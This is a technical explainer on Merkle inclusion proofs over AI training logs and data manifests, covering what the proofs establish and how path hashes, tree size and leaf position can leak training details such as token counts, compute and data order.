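# Merkle inclusion proofs over AI training logs and what they still reveal

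## What does a Merkle inclusion proof over a training log prove?

A Merkle inclusion proof is a short piece of evidence that one item belongs to a list that somebody fixed earlier. A reader can check it without seeing the other items, using only the item, a few short values and one value, typically 32 bytes long, that represents the entire list. Ralph Merkle devised the underlying structure, the hash tree or Merkle tree, in the late 1970s, and Bitcoin, file-sharing programs, version control systems and the public logs of website certificates now rely on it. AI training is a newer use. In an early proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), whoever trains a network stores the training records in a hash tree, signs the value at the top and reveals parts of the tree on request.

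A developer trains a model and keeps a training log, an ordered set of records covering the run's steps, data batches, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), settings and compute use. A regulator will want to check some of those records later. The developer can treat a data manifest, which has one record for each file or document that went into the model, in the same way.

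If the regulator asks about a training run six months after it ends, an ordinary log file is weak evidence, because the developer could have deleted, edited or regenerated it without leaving a trace. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for putting training logs in a Merkle tree. Giving the regulator a full copy of the log from the start would solve the problem, but it would reveal information the developer has good reason to guard, such as the mix of data and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern how training proceeds). In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a two-stage plan for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. The developer first hands over only hashes of its records. Later it supplies the records themselves, inside a computer cluster that both sides trust, and they must match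 the hashes.

This order of events also means that the developer has to settle its account of the run before it knows what anyone will check. Shavit compares the regulator to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee audits a training provider's work, the provider fixes the contents of the run's intervals before the committee randomly draws which ones the provider must open.

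### From eight records to one root

The tree is built with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any practical length into a fixed-length output. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a line of text or a terabyte checkpoint. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one digit of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. The most important property here is collision resistance, which Boneh and Chen (2025) define in *Applied Zero Knowledge Proofs*, a Stanford course. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are far more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one is infeasible if the function is collision-resistant.

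Take an invented training log with eight records, one for every thousand steps, numbered from 0.

| Record | Step | Data shard | Tokens so far (billions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | web-014 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 2,000 | web-015 | 8 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 3,000 | code-003 | 12 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 4,000 | web-016 | 16 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 5,000 | books-002 | 20 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 6,000 | code-004 | 24 | 2.71 |
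| 6 | 7,000 | web-017 | 28 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 8,000 | web-018 | 32 | 2.60 |

A shard is a slice of the training data, tokens are the word fragments that the model reads, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts them. The developer writes each record as a string of bytes in an agreed format, because 2.8 and 2.80 would give unrelated hashes. Hashing that string gives the record's leaf. The developer then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains.

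```
                      root
               /                \
          h0123                  h4567
         /     \                /     \
      h01       h23          h45       h67
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
```

h45 is the hash of h4 followed by h5. When the log closes, the developer gives the root to the regulator and keeps the records.

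Some months later the regulator asks for record 5. The developer opens it by sending the record together with three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. These three make up the proof path. Each is a sibling hash, the neighbour in the tree of a value that the regulator can work out alone. The first summarises one unopened record, the second two and the third four. The regulator then climbs the tree:

1. Hash record 5 to get h5.
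2. Hash h4 followed by h5 to get h45.
3. Hash h45 followed by h67 to get h4567.
4. Hash h0123 followed by h4567, and compare the result with the root received at the start.

To replace "code-004" with a more innocuous-looking shard before opening record 5, the developer would need a hash collision. The false record and its false path would have to produce the same root as the honest ones. If the inputs to the root hash differ between the two calculations, they are a collision, because they give the same output. If the inputs are the same, the same reasoning applies one level down. The records at the bottom differ, so there must be a collision at some level.

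An inclusion proof for a log of n records needs about log2(n) hashes, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the path. For a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, plus the record itself. A flat list of a million leaf hashes would take 32 megabytes.

### The standard form of a proof

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a Merkle tree for public logs in which anyone can look for wrongly issued website certificates. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), uses the same tree in a general format for signed proofs. An inclusion proof in that format has three fields: the tree size (the number of leaves), the leaf index (the position of the opened leaf, counted from 0) and the path.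 For the example, these are 8, 5 and the list h4, h67, h0123.

The regulator needs the two numbers to know on which side each sibling hash belongs. In a tree with eight leaves, the binary digits of the index, read from the right, give the side for each sibling, with 1 meaning left and 0 meaning right. Five is 101 in binary, so the first sibling goes on the left, the second on the right and the third on the left, as in the steps above. A COSE receipt also carries the log operator's signature on the root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the message, so the verifier must compute it from the record and the path before checking the signature.

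The standard also puts a 0x00 byte in front of each record and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these prefixes, a developer could pass off the 64 bytes of h4 and h5 as a record, because their hash is also in the tree.

The number of records in a log is rarely a power of two, so some paths are shorter than others. Laurie and colleagues take the largest power of two smaller than the number of leaves, put that many leaves in the left branch and the rest in the right, and repeat the split inside each branch. Seven leaves split into four and three, and the three split into two and one, so the last record's path has two hashes and the other six paths have three each. In an example receipt from Steele and colleagues, the path for leaf index 17 in a tree of size 20 has three hashes, while paths for records in the left-hand block of sixteen would have five.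 With exactly a million records, most paths have 20 hashes, but those of the last 64 records have 12.

The root alone does not fix a record's position. In the seven-leaf tree, the last record and its two-hash path would also verify as record 3 of a four-record log. The developer should therefore commit to the tree size along with the root. *OVIG* fixes the position more directly by hashing each element's number together with the element.

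Training runs can last for months, so a developer may hand over several roots as the log grows. Laurie and colleagues define a second kind of proof, the consistency proof, for this case. It shows that the later tree contains all the earlier records in their original order, followed only by new ones. If a log grows from three records to seven, the proof consists of four hashes.

### Binding and hiding

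Catalano and Fiore, in *Vector Commitments and their Applications*, compare a cryptographic commitment to a sealed envelope. It should be binding, so that the person who sealed it cannot change the content afterwards, and hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the content from the envelope. For commitments to a list, they require position binding, which means that nobody can open the same position to two different values. A hash tree with a fixed number of leaves has this property, by the collision argument above. Boneh and Chen state this as a theorem and ask their students how to make the tree hiding as well.

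Hiding is a demanding standard, defined by a test in which a reader chooses two lists and the developer secretly commits to one of them. The commitment is hiding if the reader can guess which one essentially no better than chance, even after seeing openings at positions where the two lists agree.

A plain hash tree does not hide records that a reader can guess. Suppose the reader has a root and must tell whether it comes from the log above or from a copy in which the loss in record 4 is 2.90 instead of 2.80. The reader can compute both roots and see which one matches. Because the calculation uses no secret, anyone who can guess the content can recompute the commitment. Course notes from Stanford University likewise explain that the bare hash of a single message is not a hiding commitment, because the message may be too easy to guess. A regulator who has opened record 5 also holds h4, the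 hash of record 4, and can mount a guessing attack by hashing candidates for record 4 until one matches. The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random value that the developer hashes together with each record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for valuing training data, explains that the random value makes such a commitment hiding, while collision resistance makes it binding.

### What inclusion leaves unproved

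A successful check proves only that a record with exactly these bytes was at this position in the list when the developer committed to the root.

The record may have been false from the start. If the developer wrote 24 billion tokens when the true count was 30 billion, the tree preserves the false figure just as well as it would have preserved the true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its hash trees establish the integrity of records but do not prove that the training was done correctly. The commitment does make lying riskier. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard for signed statements about software, says that transparency will not stop dishonest issuers but does hold them accountable. A developer that has committed to 24 billion can't change the figure to 30 billion unnoticed when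 an electricity bill or a former employee contradicts it.

The log may also be incomplete. The developer can leave records out, or run a second training job and never log it. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but concedes that this would not prove they hadn't also trained undisclosed models. Incompleteness is a problem for a data manifest because people often want to know whether something is absent. Inclusion proofs do little to help a publisher confirm that a certain book was *not* in the training data, unless the developer opens the entire manifest. Steele and colleagues allow for proofs of non-inclusion in other data structures, but the RFC 9162 tree supports only proofs of inclusion and consistency.

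Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show inconsistent views to different clients. Two regulators with different roots could then each receive valid proofs. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* addresses this by recording the root on a blockchain, where everyone can look up the same value.

Nothing in the Merkle tree connects the log to the model that the developer releases. Connecting them requires computation on the model itself. Shavit describes a family of methods in which the verifier reruns selected segments of training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result is close to the next. The match can only be approximate because hardware noise makes even honest reruns differ, and researchers have already found ways to fool the original version of this method. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compute a compact fingerprint of the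 model's parameters at every update, chain the fingerprints together and replay a random sample of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and raised memory use by a factor of at most 1.11, so linking the log to the model is feasible at that scale.

### Three readers

How much a proof reveals depends on who sees it. The regulator has the root, the tree size and every record it has requested, each with its path. It can request more records, and it can compare the records and paths with each other or with anything the developer has reported elsewhere.

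Someone who sees only the root, on a blockchain or in a company's published report, has 32 bytes that don't reveal how many records the log contains. This reader can use the root only to check a guess at the complete log, and the guess must match every byte of every record. Guessing correctly is conceivable if the log has eight short lines but infeasible if it has a million.

The third reader is anyone who receives a proof from the regulator, such as a court, another agency, a journalist or, after a leak, perhaps a competitor. This reader has the opened record, its path, the tree size and the leaf index, but not the other openings or the authority to demand them. They can still check the proof, because Birkholz and colleagues require only the right public key to check a receipt, not online access to the log. The developer therefore cannot technically confine a proof to the office that asked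 for it. A competitor may also have a much better idea than the regulator of what the neighbouring records are likely to contain, which makes the sibling hashes in the path more useful to them.

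## What do the hashes in a proof path give away?

Every sibling hash in a proof path exposes the records beneath it to a guessing attack. A regulator that holds h4, the hash of record 4, can guess a loss of 2.80, then 2.81, and so on through every value it considers plausible, checking each guess against h4. It can do this without further help from the developer and without the developer knowing.

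Some simpler trees reveal more. Entriken's *Storing arbitrary-length data in a Merkle tree* describes one with the facts themselves at the bottom, so a proof for one fact includes its neighbour in plain text. The RFC 9162 tree avoids this by hashing every record first.

A path also covers much more than the neighbouring record. A sibling k levels above the lowest covers 2^k records. (In trees of uneven size, some siblings cover fewer, and the last record of an odd-sized log has no neighbour, so its lowest sibling covers at least two records.) In a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) records, the 20 hashes in a path cover every record except the opened one. In principle, the regulator can therefore check a guess about any part of the log, but it has to guess all the records under a hash at once, because the developer does not supply the hashes between that hash and the records.

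### How far up the path guessing works

Record 5 reveals much of record 4. Its 24 billion tokens are the total after six records, so each record probably adds 4 billion, and record 4 should contain step 5,000 and 20 billion tokens. The regulator still has to guess the shard and the loss. Suppose the regulator considers 2,500 shard names possible and can narrow the loss to a range of 0.4. If the log gives the loss to four decimal places, that range allows 4,000 values. Record 4 then has 10 million candidates, or about 23 bits of uncertainty, since 2^23 is roughly 8 million. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates.

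Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports current search speeds from tests by the security firm Specops. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, while its far more expensive H200 data-centre chip computed 15.1 billion. The gaming card would hash all 10 million candidates for record 4 in less than half a millisecond.

For h67, the regulator has to guess records 6 and 7 together, so there are 10 million times 10 million possible pairs. It can hash the 20 million candidate records in advance, but it must then test the pairs one by one. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and two hashes with their prefix take up two blocks, so the card tests about 14 billion pairs a second.

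| Sibling hash | Records it covers | Combinations | Bits (rounded) | Time to try them all on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4 | 1 | 10^7 | 23 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| h67 | 2 | 10^14 | 47 | 2 hours |
| h0123 | 4 | 10^28 | 93 | 23 billion years |

The jump is so abrupt because each level of the tree doubles the number of unknown bits. For the same reason, making the records easier to guess extends the search by only about one level. With 10 bits of uncertainty per record instead of 23, the card would recover a block of four records in 80 seconds, but a block of eight would take nearly 3 million years.

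Security specialists want more than 93 bits. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables* (2017), a critique of how the UK's Office for National Statistics links people's records, sets the minimum at 112 bits, with every possible input equally likely. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), written about the Australian Bureau of Statistics, recommends 128. A block of four such records falls short of both standards, so a developer shouldn't treat it as hidden, even though searching it would take a lot of computation.

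The table's figures also hold only if knowing one record tells the reader nothing about the next, which is often false for settings. For example, a log's records might contain only the step number, a constant batch size and the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). Learning rates commonly follow a formula with a few chosen numbers, such as the peak rate, the length of the warm-up and the final rate. A reader who guesses those numbers can recompute every record in the log. If there are 100 million plausible combinations, the gaming card can test all of them against a block of 1,024 records in about 11 seconds. In practice the reader would find the numbers from the lowest sibling, then use the higher siblings to confirm that the developer never departed from the schedule. Whether a search succeeds depends on the total uncertainty in the block, however many records it contains.

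In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that a verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. They point out that if a hash covered a single token of a language model's output in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier could recover the token by hashing every possible message, since the model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. For longer outputs, they assume as a generous upper bound that an attacker could match the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. This is enough to recover any sequence of three tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many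 network frames together.

Even at that speed, a block of four records from the table would take one chip more than a million years. A thousand chips would need about 1,600 years. Cankaya and colleagues note that a chip built for longer inputs would probably be ten to a hundred times slower.

They also point out that the attack fails if the hashed data includes metadata the verifier doesn't know, such as exact timestamps. A training log may have some of this protection by accident. If record 4 included the time to the microsecond, and the regulator knew it only to within an hour, there would be 3.6 billion times as many candidates, and the gaming card's search would take up to 15 days instead of less than a millisecond. A timestamp in whole seconds would multiply the work by only 3,600.

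### Taxi licences and domain names

In 2014, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. It had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's medallion number with a hash made using MD5, an older hash function. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan investigated a driver with a seemingly impossible amount of business and recognised the driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character 0. That was probably a data-entry error, but it showed him how the city had made the codes. Licence and medallion numbers follow fixed patterns, and by his count only about 22 million were possible. He hashed them all in under two minutes, and within an hour he had used about ten computers to restore the numbers throughout the dataset. Public lists linked licence numbers to drivers' names, so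 anyone could work out who drove each trip and estimate their earnings.

The taxi hashes were an easier target than the leaves of a training log. Each taxi hash covered one short field, while a leaf covers an entire record, so a reader has to guess every field correctly to find a match. The taxi data also had the trip details in plain text next to the hashes.

Hashed domain names are a closer parallel, because there too a query about one entry returns the hashes of its neighbours. DNSSEC signs answers from the internet's directory of names. When somebody asks for a name that does not exist, the server proves that it is missing by returning the existing names that would come just before and after it. The original version, NSEC, returned those names in plain text, so anyone could copy the full list by asking repeatedly. The operator of the .uk domain called this a "show-stopper". A later version,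 NSEC3, returns hashes of the neighbouring names instead.

Wander, Schwittmann and colleagues (2014), in *GPU-based NSEC3 Hash Breaking*, tested how much protection the hashes gave. They first collected 345,000 hashes from .com by asking for random names that didn't exist. Then they guessed, using three methods:

- They tried every possible short name.
- They took 7.1 million known names from public lists and made variants by inserting common strings of letters.
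- They trained a simple statistical model on the names they had already found and had it generate likely new ones.

Wander and Schwittmann recovered 64% of the DNSSEC names in .com in four and a half days. They reported in 2013 that their tool computed 1.8 billion hashes a second on a high-end gaming card of that period. That is about a fifteenth of the RTX 5090's SHA-256 rate.

NSEC3 includes a salt, but every name in a zone (the set of names under one operator's control, such as .com) shares the same one, and the operator publishes it. The .com salt was empty when Wander and colleagues surveyed the top-level domains in May 2014, so their main result is weak evidence about salts. Wander's 2017 follow-up, *Measurement Survey of Server-Side DNSSEC Adoption*, provides better evidence. Wander collected hashes from nearly all top-level domains and recovered 4.5 million of 5.7 million names, or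 79%, in about two weeks with seven graphics cards. The recovery rate was 91% for .eu, which had a salt in the 2014 survey, and 75% for .com. Hardaker and Dukhovni, in *Guidance for NSEC3 Parameter Settings*, explain that a constant public salt does not change how much work the attack takes, since the attacker includes it in every guess. They advise operators to leave it out.

Slower hashing did not help much either. The .la domain hashed each name 150 extra times, and Wander still recovered 96% of its names. Only 39% were recovered for .jp, which used eight extra rounds, presumably because the dictionary suited Japanese names less well. Mitchell, in *Taking the DNS for a Walk; NSEC3 Prevalence and Recoverability*, recovered 44% of names across the 20,000 top zones that use NSEC3. Success seems to depend mainly on how well the attacker can predict the names, so a well-informed competitor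 can learn more from a proof path than a stranger with more graphics cards.

Domain names are unusually predictable, however. Hardaker and Dukhovni note that people choose them to be memorable and that they appear in many other places, such as email logs and web links. The network registry APNIC (2024) reported the argument that all domain names must be assumed to be public, which would defeat the purpose of hashing them. In training logs, round-number settings and numbered shards are about as predictable as domain names, but a loss recorded to seven digits is much less so.

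### Why the record's number does not help

Like *OVIG*, *PrivaDE* (2025), a scheme for evaluating data before a sale, hashes each record together with its position in the list. This doesn't make the neighbouring record harder to guess, because the reader knows the position, just as an attacker knows the public salt in NSEC3. The proof gives the leaf index of the opened record, so if that is record 5, for example, the reader knows that its neighbour is record 4 and puts a 4 in front of every candidate.

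Numbering has some effect on privacy, because two identical records no longer have the same hash and the reader can't use one table of hashes for every position in the tree. Searching for one particular neighbour still takes just as long as before. This is not a flaw in *OVIG*, where the training data is public and the design doesn't promise data privacy in disputes. But a developer who used the leaf format for a confidential log would get no secrecy from it, because the extra input has to be secret, as a proper salt is. Entriken adds that even a separate random value for every record is open to brute force if the reader can predict it.

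### Matching a block against a public dataset

With a data manifest, even the hashes near the top of the tree can reveal something. Suppose a manifest lists 16,777,216 (2^24) documents, including a public dataset of 10 million documents in their published order. The regulator asks for leaf 5,000,000 and sees that it is document 1,200,000 of the public dataset. If the developer kept the order, leaf 5,000,001 must be document 1,200,001, and so on in both directions. The regulator can download the dataset, write a record for each document in the same format as the opened record, and compute the hashes of whole blocks.

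The regulator has just one candidate for each hash, so it doesn't need to search. The path has 24 hashes, and the lowest 22 would all match because the blocks under them lie entirely within the public dataset. The largest of these blocks covers 2,097,152 documents, and together the 22 matches confirm 4,194,303 documents besides the one the regulator opened. The top two hashes cover a mixture of the public dataset and other material, so the regulator could match them only by reproducing the other material too. At 5 kilobytes a document, checking the 22 hashes means hashing about 21 gigabytes of text, which takes an ordinary computer minutes.

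For this to work, the regulator must know the exact bytes of every record in the block, the order of the records, and the format of the leaves. The opened record shows the format unless the leaves include a secret salt. Getting the bytes right is a more common obstacle, because no hash will match if the developer extracted the text from web pages with different software or changed the line endings. Changing a single character in one document changes the hash of the whole block, and the regulator can't distinguish this from a block of completely different documents. A mismatch is therefore little evidence that the documents are missing from the manifest, though a match proves that they are in it.

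Ordinary data cleaning often prevents the large matches. If a filter removes 1% of the documents at random, a run of 64 consecutive documents survives intact about half the time, but a run of 1,024 survives only about once in 30,000 times. The lower hashes in the path may still match. If the developer has published its cleaning code, the regulator can run the same filter and recover the large matches too.

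Shuffling the manifest also breaks up the blocks, unless the developer used a standard shuffling routine with a guessable starting number such as 42. Shuffling does not protect the neighbouring document. If that document comes from the public dataset, it has 10 million candidates, as record 4 in the training log does, so the same arithmetic applies. The regulator identifies the neighbour at once and could identify the next two documents in about two hours, but it could not identify a block of four.

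### Documents that only some people can guess

Designers of file storage have dealt with both kinds of attack. Convergent encryption derives the key from a file's content, so identical files always produce identical encrypted copies. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) describes a known weakness, the confirmation-of-a-file attack, in which someone who already has a file can tell whether a user has stored it. Matching a public dataset is the same attack on a larger scale. Wilcox-O'Hearn and his colleagues then found that an attacker who knows most of a file can also learn the rest. *convergent encryption reconsidered* (Courtès, 2008) quotes their example of a bank's form letter, pages of standard text with an account number and a password. The attacker fills in possible values until the result matches.

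Invoices, medical forms and customer-service chats in a data manifest may have the same weakness. If the only unknown part of a three-page letter is a nine-digit account number, there are a billion candidates, and a current gaming graphics card can test them all in a few seconds.

Strangers can't feasibly recover long unpublished text by guessing it and checking the hash. Cankaya and colleagues cautiously assume that only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow at each point. Each unknown token then adds about 10 bits, so a dozen are enough to pass the 112-bit minimum. A private email of a few hundred tokens has far too many possible versions to search.

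A document's author, however, has the exact text and does not need to guess it. Neither does a publisher with its own archive or a company that sold the developer its data. How much they can confirm depends on the order of the manifest. With one proof from a shuffled manifest of a million documents, a journalist can test an article against only one neighbouring leaf and will almost certainly find no match. If the developer listed a news agency's archive in order of publication, the agency could use a proof for one article to confirm thousands, as long as it could reproduce the records byte for byte.

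## What do the tree size and the record's position reveal?

A proof in the standard format also contains the tree size and the leaf index as plain numbers, which a reader can use without guessing anything. Steele and colleagues warn that a receipt can leak the length of the log at the time of inclusion. In their example, a log stores only breach notices, so anyone who sees the receipt for one notice learns how many breaches came before it. A developer that kept a separate log of safety incidents during training would have the same problem.

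An early draft of that standard, *Concise Encoding of Signed Merkle Tree Proofs*, warned that an attacker might derive private information from the leaf index as well. The draft made the tree size optional and offered path types that omit the index. The published standard requires both numbers for an RFC 9162 tree, and its privacy section mentions the log's length but not the index. In a log of breach notices, the index reveals just as much as the length, because leaf 17 has 17 notices before it.

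### Working out a missing tree size

If the developer leaves out the tree size, a reader can often recover it from the index and the number of hashes in the path. In one example receipt from Steele and colleagues, the path for leaf 17 has three hashes. Leaves are numbered from zero, so leaf 17 is the eighteenth record and the log has at least 18 records.

For any log of 18 to 32 records, the splitting rule from Laurie and colleagues puts the first 16 on the left, so leaf 17 is the second record on the right. One hash in its path covers the left branch, and the other two must come from inside the right branch. If the right branch holds only two records, leaf 17 needs one hash from it, its neighbour's. It needs two hashes if the branch holds three or four records, and three if it holds five to eight.

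| Records in the log | Hashes in the path of leaf 17 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 2 |
| 19–20 | 3 |
| 21–24 | 4 |
| 25–32 | 5 |
| 33–64 | 6 |

Three hashes therefore mean 19 or 20 records, and the true number is 20. Another example receipt opens leaf 8 with a single hash, so its log must have exactly nine records. Nine records split into eight and one, so the last record's path contains only the hash of the first eight. A tenth record would be paired with leaf 8 and add a second hash.

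In a larger log, how precisely a proof reveals the log's size depends on the opened record's position. Take a log of exactly a million records. Leaf 500,000 has a path of 20 hashes, which fits any size from 524,289 to 1,048,576. Leaf 900,000 also has a path of 20 hashes, but its higher index narrows the range to 917,505 to 1,048,576. Opening several records narrows the range further. The last record, leaf 999,999, has a path of 12 hashes, which fits only a size of 1,000,000. A regulator is quite likely to ask for this record because it contains the run's totals.

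Leaving out the index as well helps a little more. The verifier still has to know on which side each hash belongs, so the draft standard replaces the index with a list of directions. For leaf 17 in a log of 20, the directions are left, right, left. Record 5 of 8 and record 9 of 12 have the same directions, so the reader can't tell the three apart. But this ambiguity arises only for records in the right branch. For a record in the left branch, which holds at least half the log, the directions are the binary digits of the index. The reader can recognise this case because the last hash goes on the right.

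Some ledger databases sort each pair of hashes by value before combining them, so their proofs need no left-or-right directions. The reader then has only the length of the path, but a path of 20 hashes still shows that the log has more than 524,288 records.

### From a record count to tokens and compute

Suppose the developer writes one record per optimiser step (one update of the model's parameters). The number of records then equals the number of steps, and multiplying it by the tokens per step gives the total number of training tokens, D. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because each parameter needs about two operations per token to compute the model's prediction and four more to work out the correction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this approximation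 for large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token.

The first part of the calculation can be very accurate. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes models with 1.1 billion parameters that trained for 28,610 steps on 60 billion tokens. Each step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Multiplying the number of steps by the sequences per step and the tokens per sequence gives 59,999,518,720 tokens, less than one step short of 60 billion.

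A reader who had only the number 28,610 would be less certain. The batch size (the number of tokens in each step) is often a power of two, and sizes of 2^20, 2^21 and 2^22 would give plausible budgets of 30, 60 and 120 billion tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the calculation works for a large model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The batch size grew during the run, so the steps have to be counted in stages:

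| Tokens per step | Tokens processed at this batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 252 million | 63 |
| 8 million | 2.87 trillion | 359,000 |
| 16 million | 12.73 trillion | 796,000 |
| Total | 15.6 trillion | 1.15 million |

If "16 million" is 2^24 rounded, and the smaller batch sizes are rounded the same way, the total falls to 1.10 million steps. Either figure is compatible with the learning-rate schedule in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which spans 1.2 million steps.

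A competitor who saw 1.15 million records and assumed 16 million tokens per step throughout would arrive at 18.5 trillion tokens, 18% too many. The competitor would then estimate the training compute at 4.5 × 10^25 operations, while the correct total gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25, the figure Meta reports.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both estimates are around four times that threshold, so the 18% error from the batch size doesn't change whether the model exceeds it. The error would matter much more to a rival trying to work out Meta's data budget. Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed the threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens, at about step 437,000, 38% of the way through the log.

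To make such an estimate, the reader must know how many steps each record covers, the batch size at each stage and the number of parameters. The log must also cover the entire run. The opened record may supply some of this information. In the invented log of eight records, record 5 lists step 6,000 and 24 billion tokens, or 4 million tokens per step. Its index shows that the log has one record per thousand steps. A tree size of 8 therefore means that the run lasted 8,000 steps and, if the batch size stayed the same, used 32 billion tokens.

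The parameter count is harder to get right for mixture-of-experts models, because they use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula needs the active count. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. A reader who used the total parameter count would get 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

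A reader who already knows the compute can reverse the calculation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers publish commitments at every training step and attach a running count of operations to each proof about a step. The architecture stays private, and they argue that outsiders could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale.

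The running count, however, narrows the scale considerably. Two readings at known steps give the operations per step, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 3.9 × 10^19 in the final stage. Dividing that by six gives the parameter count times the batch size in tokens. A batch of 16 million tokens then implies 405 billion parameters, 8 million implies 810 billion, and 32 million implies about 200 billion. A competitor would have few candidates left and may be able to rule some out from the model's price or speed.

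### Position as time or alphabetical rank

In a chronological log, the index gives the time of a record. Leaf 900,000 of a million is 90% of the way through the run, if each record covers the same number of steps. RFC 9162 does not require strict chronological order, so in some logs the position gives only an approximate time.

When a record was used can matter because developers change the data during training. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta increased the share of non-English text, added more recent web pages in the later stages and cut back sources it had come to consider poor. After the main stage, it trained the model on long sequences for roughly 800 billion more tokens. At 16 million tokens per step, that is about 50,000 steps, or the last 4% of a log covering both stages. A publisher whose proof placed its archive in those final steps could infer that the developer had used it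 for long-context training, and might then ask for a higher licence fee.

In a data manifest sorted by title, a record's index is its alphabetical rank. An index of 620,000 means that 620,000 titles come before that record's, which is rarely useful to know unless the reader has a similar list to compare it with.

Sorting the manifest by document hash makes its size easy to estimate, because hashes are spread evenly over their range. If a document's hash is a quarter of the way through that range and its index is 250,000, the manifest has about a million entries. The typical error of this estimate is about 1,700 entries, or 0.2%, so a single document's hash and index can replace a missing tree size.

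### Proving that a document is absent

A sorted manifest lets the developer prove that a document is *not* in it. The blog post *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* explains the method with a tree over the numbers 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14. To prove that 8 is missing, the server opens 7 and 9. The reader checks that their positions are consecutive, which leaves no room for 8.

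To prove in this way that a novel is missing from a manifest sorted by title, the developer has to open the records for two other works. The novel's publisher needs their titles to check the order, so it learns that both works are in the manifest. Each leaf is the hash of an entire record, so the publisher also sees everything else in those records, such as the source and the download date, unless the developer has hashed the titles separately.

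NSEC had the same weakness with domain names, and in both cases the person asking can choose the query. Someone who wants to know whether a rival's encyclopedia is in the manifest can ask about an invented title that would come immediately after it. If the encyclopedia is there, it will be one of the two neighbours in the proof. If not, the proof discloses the work that comes before the gap. A regulator that passes on publishers' requests could refuse invented titles, but only if it recognised them.

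These proofs are also unreliable if the developer built the tree dishonestly. The developer could place 7 next to 9 and put 8 at the far end, then prove to one person that 8 is present and to another that it is absent. The blog post suggests fixing this by including in every internal node the smallest and largest items beneath it. A proof must then show these limits at every level, and the reader checks that they agree.

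The repair makes ordinary inclusion proofs leak more. At each level, the opened record's block joins the block next to it, which extends the range in one direction and discloses one new item. In a manifest of 2^20 documents, proving that one document is present would disclose 20 others, including its immediate neighbour and the manifest's first and last entries (unless the opened document is itself first or last).

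The post recommends a Merkle trie instead, a tree in which an item's own digits, usually those of its hash, determine its position. To prove that an item is absent, the developer shows either that its position is empty or that another item occupies the end of the path. The proof reveals at most one other entry, normally only as a hash, which is much less than a pair of opened records reveals. Anyone who has the other document can still recognise it from the hash.

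### What dated roots show

A developer that hands over several roots during a run also reveals how fast the run is going. In RFC 9162, the log operator signs each root together with the tree size and a timestamp in milliseconds. Steele and colleagues' consistency receipts contain the old and new tree sizes. In their example, the tree grows from 20 records to 104, so anyone who knows the dates of the two roots can divide the 84 added records by the time between them.

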